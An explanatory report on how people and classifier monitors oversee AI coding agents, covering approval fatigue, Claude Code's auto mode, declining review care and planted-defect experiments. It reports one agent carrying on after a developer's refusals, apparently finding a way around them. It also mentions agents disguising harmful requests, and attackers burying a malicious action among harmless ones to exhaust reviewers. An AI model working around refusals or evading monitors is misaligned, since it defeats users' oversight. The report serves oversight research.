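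Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that a fairer test probably wouldn't close it, but its size depends on which commands the testers saw. The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside the company, as Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused, which researchers would need to know to separate the testers' caution from their skill.

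Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe.

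### Stepping in or looking away

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) linked the sessions of individual Claude Code users over time. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

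Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, since it spares the user from reviewing hundreds of harmless commands.

The same figures could come from experienced users watching less. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 1,000 actions and the experienced user 9 times in 3,000, so the experienced user interrupts less often per action. Turns do seem to be getting longer. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users can also stop an action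 by refusing a permission prompt, which does not count as an interruption.

The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that trust grew, either. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some users may have needed a while to set it up the way they had always wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

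The survey by Wu and colleagues partly tests the change-of-strategy explanation. If developers compensated for giving agents more freedom, those who gave the most should have used more safeguards or reviewed the remaining requests more closely. Wu and colleagues compared the freedom that developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how they approved seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave more freedom also approved actions without close review more often. They did not use more safeguards either. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The survey did not test whether those who interrupted most read prompts least.

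Users who stop reading commands may also leave important decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But the agent largely set the direction of the work, even though the analysts were experts.

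The most plausible explanation combines the two. Experienced users still notice when an agent is heading the wrong way, but they no longer examine most of its commands. They can therefore stop an agent that spends ten minutes on a bad approach, but a deletion that takes one second finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

### Fatigue, familiarity and preference

Some developers say they pay less attention to permission requests over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about the requests, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Others blamed deadlines or the number of prompts.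 Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, though people tend to overstate their own diligence.

Some of this inattention is selective. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests, which roughly matches the risks involved. Wu and colleagues found less care, perhaps because they asked how often people approved each kind of action without close review. The share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

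Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not much more careful with its commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. Developers may feel that reviewing the code is enough, but a command can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code.

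Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents riskier work, or follow news about them closely, probably differ from other users in ways that the survey did not measure. This is a more likely explanation than that hearing about accidents makes people careless.

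If a tool learns from a user's approvals, the reasons for them matter. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that treats 50 approvals from a tired user as a decision to allow such commands would create a broad rule that the user never chose.

Asking people to write rules in advance, while they are still fresh, may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Fewer of the actions that went too far were blocked when participants wrote rules than when they approved each action or a model reviewed the actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

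### Handing approval to another model

Companies have responded by having a second model decide most approvals. Anthropic made its version, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project needs no approval. The second model, a classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands, unless a narrow allow-rule covers them. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

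The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a bad command approved. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of routine actions but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

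OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same. Amazon has added a similar feature to Kiro, and Cursor's *Auto-review* describes another. All four leave few decisions to the user:

| System | Actions that go to the second model | When the user still gets a prompt |
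|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent chooses to ask |
| Codex | Actions that would leave the sandbox | About 3 times in 10,000 actions, in OpenAI's illustration |
| Kiro | Actions that the user's own rules do not cover | For about 2% of reviewed actions |
| Cursor | Actions that allow-rules and the sandbox do not settle | At least once in about 7% of chats |

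In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, a user approving by hand would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three. The rarer prompts should also be more worth reading, because a larger share of them would involve dangerous commands. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would block about nine dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, so nearly one in five blocked commands would be dangerous. If every command produced a prompt, one prompt in 1,000 would involve a dangerous command.

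When a command is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task, so most blocked commands do not lead to a prompt. This is convenient if the new way is safe, but users cannot always tell whether it is. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

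Users also get less practice reviewing commands. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they have to judge the most dangerous commands after approving few ordinary ones, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Users who rely on the classifier have moved their trust to it from the agent, with little evidence of how well it works. They may notice when it blocks a harmless action, but allowing a dangerous one is a silent error, so their trust could keep rising even if the classifier were getting worse.

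Users can prevent some of these errors by giving more precise instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Precise instructions would not help against an agent that hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks.

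Outside tests of auto mode offer limited reassurance, because Anthropic commissioned the tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, and the academic study *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with a different model as the classifier.

Even a reliable reviewer reduces harm only if users do not respond by taking much greater risks. In the experiment, the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, about an eighth as many. If developers responded to the classifier by leaving agents alone for longer or on riskier tasks, and the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, about as many would get through as when people reviewed them.

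## What people miss when they review an agent's finished work

A user who has approved an agent's commands without reading them can still catch its mistakes in the finished work. Developers usually do this by reviewing a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone has to accept before they become part of a project. Developers can spend longer on a pull request than on a permission prompt, and can run the code as well as read it. But they also have far more to read, and may have to find one wrong line among hundreds of good ones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 of whom named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

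### Rising approvals and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied seven months of reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. For the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them (11,429 reviews in all), they compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review at the start of reviewers' records to 0.79 at the end. Yet the typical wait between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that the requests spent longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time inspecting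 them.

The approval rates are low because most reviews were comments that neither approved the code nor asked for changes. The rate therefore depends on how often people comment as well as on what they accept. Someone who comments twice on each pull request before approving it has an approval rate of 33%, and someone who comments once has a rate of 50%, though both approve the same code. Part of the rise in approval rates could come from shorter discussions.

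Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, of 14.5 points. They pooled everyone's reviews, sorted them by the reviewer's experience at the time, and compared the first tenth (27.9% approved) with the last (42.4%). The rise may partly reflect a difference between heavy and light reviewers. The typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, while 52 people did 50 or more, so if the last tenth consists of the highest-numbered reviews, it comes almost entirely from heavy reviewers. If 100 people did ten reviews each and always approved 25%, and another ten people did 100 each and always approved 45%, the approval rate would be 27% over everyone's first ten reviews and 45% after that, even though no one's own rate had changed.

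Much of the difference between the two figures may arise simply because one compares halves and the other compares tenths. A steady rise that produces a 6.7-point gap between the averages of the two halves would produce a gap of about 12 points between the first and last tenths. The comparison of halves is still safer to rely on, because it compares each reviewer with their own earlier record.

### Better code or weaker reviews

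In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% to about 39%. So reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. But this comparison does not follow individual reviewers, because only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods. The human-written code may also have changed, for example if developers began giving simple fixes to agents and keeping the harder ones for themselves.

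Four explanations for the rise remain. The agents may have improved. Reviewers may have been too strict at first and learned that the code was better than they had assumed. They may have had too many requests to read properly, or they may have grown used to the requests and paid them less attention.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. Instead, reviewers left fewer comments, and the drop was largest among those whose approval rate rose. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. A person with good reason to trust an agent can also sensibly inspect its work less.

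The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, since improvements to the agents should show up as an effect of the date. Experience made approval more likely for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse, and on average the date made little difference. However, experience and the date always increase together, and 17 reviews are too few to tell their effects apart reliably. People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, about nine points each. This makes it less likely that an improvement in one agent alone explains the change, but all three were updated in 2025, so improvements in all of them could still explain it.

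Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the code. Without one, a rise from 30 approvals in 100 reviews to 37 could be good or bad news. If the agents produced seven more sound pull requests than before, reviewers who approve only sound code would approve seven more. If the code was no better, reviewers may have let seven faulty ones through. The explanations predict different things about the faults:

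| Explanation | Share of submitted code with faults | Share of approved code with faults |
|---|---|---|
| The agents improved | Falls | Stays the same or falls |
| Reviewers had been too strict | Stays the same | Stays about the same |
| Reviewers had too much to read | Stays the same | Rises |
| Reviewers habituated | Stays the same | Rises |

A count of faults would still not distinguish between the last two. Researchers would also need to know how much work each reviewer had waiting, and whether the same people missed faults on days with little work.

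### Planted defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work, so they knew how many each participant faced. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed an automatic check in another, and passed the check in the third despite containing a silent defect. Participants could not hand over their code until it passed the check, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

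In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily identified the fault when the check failed, because a comment beside the check pointed to it. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 75% for the refund defect to 8% for one that merged two classes when the second began just as the first ended. The average across these six defects is therefore a poor estimate of what reviewers catch in real projects.

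More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work did not seem to teach people how to check it.

People who missed a defect were usually confident in their code. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects people fixed and 4.12 for those they missed.

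People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably separated success from failure.

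### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each person got with each silent defect:

| How the attempt ended | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
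| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the person did more than the required check, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of them. The most common problem was that they did not ask what specifically could be wrong. Rerunning the supplied example gives the same reassuring result every time, and asking the agent to check its own code may only repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. One successful participant noticed that the example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tried it, and saw the code fail.

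Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks for about the same share of defects in both rounds (about 92% in the first and 91% in the second), but their checks improved. The share of attempts that produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which the person recognised it rose from 31% to 54%.

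One participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is sensible in an experiment but less so at work, where hidden defects are rarer and nobody has planted them. Each person also saw the correct, silent and visible cases in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed which task to distrust. Practice with the tasks may also have helped. The improvement is therefore probably larger than a developer would achieve after learning of one missed bug.

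### The shortcuts developers take

Professional developers describe similar habits. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers, most of them with at least seven years' experience, explained how they supervise coding agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly relied on reviewing the result. To get through those reviews they used four shortcuts, each of which lets certain mistakes through:

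| Shortcut | Mistakes it lets through |
|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is right | No test covers the fault |
| Skimming the code and the agent's summary of it | The fault looks plausible, or the summary omits it |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The fault takes expertise to see |

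Many developers draft the plan together with the agent, which helps explain why they treat it as proof of what the agent did. One said that only the end result mattered, but then described judging it by looking at the plan. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So the plan is the part of the work users know best, and reading it is much quicker than reading the code. But in the refund task, a plan to "subtract refunds from the total" would have looked correct even though the code did something else.

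Tests are better evidence, because they run the code itself. Some of the developers recognised that this shortcut is only as good as the tests, and one thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for writing good ones. Those tests would have to catch more than the check provided in the experiment, which every silent defect passed. If the agent also writes the tests, it may leave out the case it misunderstood.

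The last shortcut leads developers to check work less carefully in areas they know little about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

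Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Agents produce a great deal of code, and developers find it harder to understand than their own. Each correction may also change other parts of the code, so developers feel they have to read everything again. Some do read it all. One developer reads and approves every line of serious work because colleagues will ask in meetings exactly how the code behaves.

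The interviews cannot show how often each shortcut leads to a missed error. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The shortcuts are probably riskier on long tasks, where the agent has more chances to depart from its plan and the developer has more to skim.

### Choices with no wrong answer

A reviewer should look at choices as well as errors. An analyst may have to choose between two reasonable methods, and no test can show that either is wrong. Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts examined who really makes such choices.

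In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked the analysts to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for its members. To decide, the analysts had to settle four questions of method. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes one of them, which was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. For each question, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's instructions forbade it to falsify data and told it to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

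The analysts followed the agent in 86% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many had no firm view to begin with, but those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that neither research experience nor the analysts' trust in AI reliably changed the effect.

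The small choices also shaped the conclusion. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from only the options the agent had favoured on the four questions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, not planned in advance, but it suggests that a manager who reviews only the final recommendation would miss the small choices through which the agent influenced it.

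When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were not necessarily hiding anything, since someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason without saying where it came from. But a written justification is therefore weak evidence that a person weighed the alternatives. Turner likewise concludes that people's own reports of how much they relied on AI are weak evidence of how much they did.

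Because both options were defensible, the 86% measures deference, not missed errors. Following the agent may even have been reasonable overall. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the work also took less time. Deference becomes a problem when many analysts use the same model. If it always chooses crop per hectare, a dozen separate teams could reach the same conclusion and seem to confirm one another, even though they all followed the same model's choice.

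The trial covered a single session of about an hour, so it cannot show whether deference grows with use. Deference was already high at the start, which leaves little room for growth. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes, but the main effect is too large for this to matter much.

### Why trust survives a missed error, and what makes people look again

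A reviewer who misses a silent error counts the work as a success, so the error neither lowers their trust nor prompts them to check more carefully. In the Beta model, the example user's trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.69 if they notice every error. It would settle at 0.86 if they caught only 39% of the errors, the rate in the experiment, and at 0.97 if they caught 8%, the rate for the hardest defect to find.

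Checking an agent's work can increase misplaced trust in it. Someone who accepts code without looking at it may at least suspect that they have taken a risk. Most participants who missed a defect had rerun the code or questioned the agent, and they treated the result as evidence that the code worked. One said that after the tests and the required check had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

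A visible failure gives people a reason to look again. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. It is less clear whether this effect lasts or helps people catch other kinds of errors. In the experiment, people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after the failure, but 1 of the 11 that followed an intervening task with correct code.

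Chance is a likely reason for the 9% rate, since the 11 attempts came from only six people. The published totals also disagree by one defect, which matters in a group this small. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that one success may be enough to end the renewed attention, but that alone should have returned the rate to about 39%.

Judging by the improvement between the two rounds, learning about an error they had missed seems to help people more than seeing the agent visibly fail. Both show that the agent can be wrong, which most users already know, but a missed error also shows people that their way of checking did not work. Participants changed how they checked, but their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

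People also check more carefully when more depends on the answer. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and the developer who reads every line does so because colleagues will ask about it. But extra effort helps only if it goes into the right checks, and someone who spends another ten minutes rerunning the supplied example will learn nothing new. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that agents list the requirements that the passing tests do not cover, which would give the reviewer somewhere to start, but they have not tested this idea.

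Participants saw their results after three short tasks, but in ordinary work people may find out about a missed error too late to learn much from it. A fault in how a program handles refunds might surface months after the review, when a customer complains, and the developer who fixes it may not be the person who approved the code.

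## Which patterns signal that oversight is failing

A fault that surfaces months after a review is found too late to prevent the harm, so teams want earlier warning. Coding tools can record much of the data this would require, such as which commands a developer approved, how quickly, and under which standing permissions. But a pattern in these records is a useful warning only if people who show it go on to miss more errors than people who don't. For most of the obvious candidates, nobody knows whether this is true, because nobody counted the errors people missed.

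| Pattern in the user's record | Link to missed errors | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A long run without visible errors | Precedes them in laboratory search tasks | The agent is reliable |
| Many earlier prompts in the session | Precedes them in one test with a coding agent, but across different people | People with long sessions do different work |
| Very short decision times | Accompany them | The command is familiar |
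| Ever broader standing permissions | Accompany harm in public reports | The project is low-risk |
| Approvals rise while comments or checks fall | Neither shown | The agent's work has improved |
| A quick return to old habits after an error | Neither shown | The error had a known cause, now fixed |
| High stated confidence | Neither shown | The work is correct |

### Signs that come before missed errors

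The best-supported warning sign is a long run with no noticed errors. In search experiments, people missed far more targets when the experimenters made targets rarer. A developer who hasn't seen an agent fail for weeks is similarly more likely to miss an error if one occurs. But a clean record could also mean that the agent made no errors.

The only warning sign that researchers have measured in users of a coding agent before a known error appeared is the number of prompts the user had already answered. In Anthropic's test, testers caught a smaller share of planted commands later in a session. A team could limit how many prompts one person answers in a sitting, but that would help only if the prompts themselves tired people.

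### Signs that only accompany missed errors

People who decide quickly often miss more. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects, find fewer targets and decide faster that nothing is there. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people also spent less time on tasks where they missed the defect. Speed is probably more a symptom than a cause, because in other search experiments, making people wait did not stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones. A developer who has seen the same harmless command a thousand times can safely approve it in half a second. Decision time relative to the length of the command would be a better sign, since nobody can read a 40-line script in two seconds.

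Slow responses can also signal that oversight is failing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The paper proposes tracking the time from an agent's action to the fix, which grows when flags pile up faster than people can review them. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so 5,000 flags from one incident would take them nearly two years.

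Broad standing permissions often appear in reports of harm, such as those that Zhong and colleagues collected. Since every report describes a problem, the collection cannot show whether users with narrower permissions have fewer problems. The mechanism is clear, however, because a user cannot refuse a command they never see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" choices as reducing fatigue but also silently widening what the agent may do.

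Broad permissions would be a poor warning sign because most users have granted them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It would probably be more informative if a developer broadened a permission shortly before the agent started work on a live database.

### Signs with no demonstrated link

Rising approvals and falling comments go together, but better code would produce the same pattern, and nobody has linked either change to missed errors. Among the 400 GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, the correlation between the change in a person's comments and the change in their approvals was −0.56.

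Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined whether the wording of the same reviewers' comments could give an earlier warning. Comments did not become steadily less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for a specific change. Approval rates tended to change before how technical the comments were, with little evidence of the reverse, so the wording would be a poor early warning of rising approvals. They also trained a classifier to tell a reviewer's later comments from their earlier ones, and it scored a little over 60% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Even a perfect score would only have shown that earlier and later comments differed, since nobody knew which reviews had missed a fault.

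The evidence that people soon return to old habits after an error is even more limited. It comes mainly from the 11 attempts in which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants encountered a silent defect one task after a visible failure. A quick return can also be sensible if the developer has found and fixed the cause.

Stated confidence was no better as a warning sign in the same experiment, where people who missed a defect were almost as confident as people who fixed one. Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked were more useful, though mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Decision times and refusals should probably also be compared within one person, because some people are always quick or always strict.

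### Why the approval rate is ambiguous

An approval rate can rise because the commands have improved, because the reviewer has become more lenient, or because the reviewer can no longer tell safe commands from dangerous ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the last two causes. It assumes that every command arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous commands arouse more on average, but some safe commands arouse more than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses a command when suspicion passes a cut-off called the criterion.

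To measure the reviewer's ability, researchers need the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous commands the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands the reviewer refuses. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of command, the distance between the two peaks is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(17%) is −0.95 and z(4%) is −1.75. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good commands from bad ones. With a d′ of 1 and equal numbers of each, a reviewer could judge about 69% correctly.

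Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session, as it did across Anthropic's testers. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates, so those in this example are invented. The last column assumes that one command in 100 is dangerous:

| Point in the session | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (invented) | d′ | All commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 4% | 0.80 | 95.9% |
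| Late, if false alarms fall | 5% | 1% | 0.68 | 99.0% |
| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 4% | 0.11 | 96.0% |

Suppose a reviewer lets through 95% of dangerous commands. If false alarms have fallen to 1%, the reviewer can still tell good commands from bad almost as well as before but has become more lenient, and the approval rate jumps. If false alarms have stayed at 4%, the reviewer has almost lost that ability and refuses commands nearly at random, but the approval rate hardly changes. A team that tracked only approvals would notice the lenient reviewer and miss the one who had almost lost the ability to judge.

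The two reviewers also need different help. If the lenient reviewer went back to refusing 4% of harmless commands, they would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones, close to the original 17%. The other reviewer would have to refuse about one harmless command in seven to catch 17% of the dangerous ones again. Reminding that reviewer to be stricter would mostly produce more false alarms, so rest or clearer prompts would help more.

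Search experiments suggest that reviewers are more likely to become lenient than to get worse at telling errors from correct work. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets stayed much the same. However, those experiments varied how rare the targets were, and a long session with an agent also adds tiredness and competing work.

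### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If prompts wear reviewers down, a system that asks for approval more often could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a computer simulation in which no people took part. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a capacity *C*. Each further request then lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

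chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Simple rules and a language model scored how risky each one was, and only actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. The lowest rate was 42%, when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through when the reviewer saw everything, and the lowest rate was 22%, when the reviewer saw 72%.

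An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that asked for approval of 88% of harmless actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. A system that asked for approval of 26% blocked every attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer is also far better than the people Anthropic tested, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer catches 20% even when exhausted. Two thirds of the simulated actions counted as dangerous, compared with very few in ordinary work. Companies therefore can't use the simulation to decide how many prompts to show, but it is a reason to measure how real reviewers' catch rates change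 as requests accumulate.

Measuring a reviewer's miss rate would require agreement on what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious one labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. With labels like these, a reviewer's apparent miss rate depends heavily on whose labels are used as the standard.

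### Planting errors to test reviewers

Planted errors largely avoid this dispute if they are clearly wrong, and they reveal a reviewer's catch rate before real harm occurs. Airports have long used them. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they found it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

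The planted threat images do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with bags. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats, but they may have found some of them by recognising the images as fake. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how much the fakes helped, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating 88% as the detection rate for real threats.

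Tests are also less informative when reviewers can guess that they are being tested. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes undercover tests in which people carried forbidden items through American checkpoints. At 40 airports, screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff ran them, and some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. Nearly 14% of airports sent in no results for the planted X-ray images in the 2013 financial year, partly because the software did not work on new machines. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results and later marked the recommendation as implemented.

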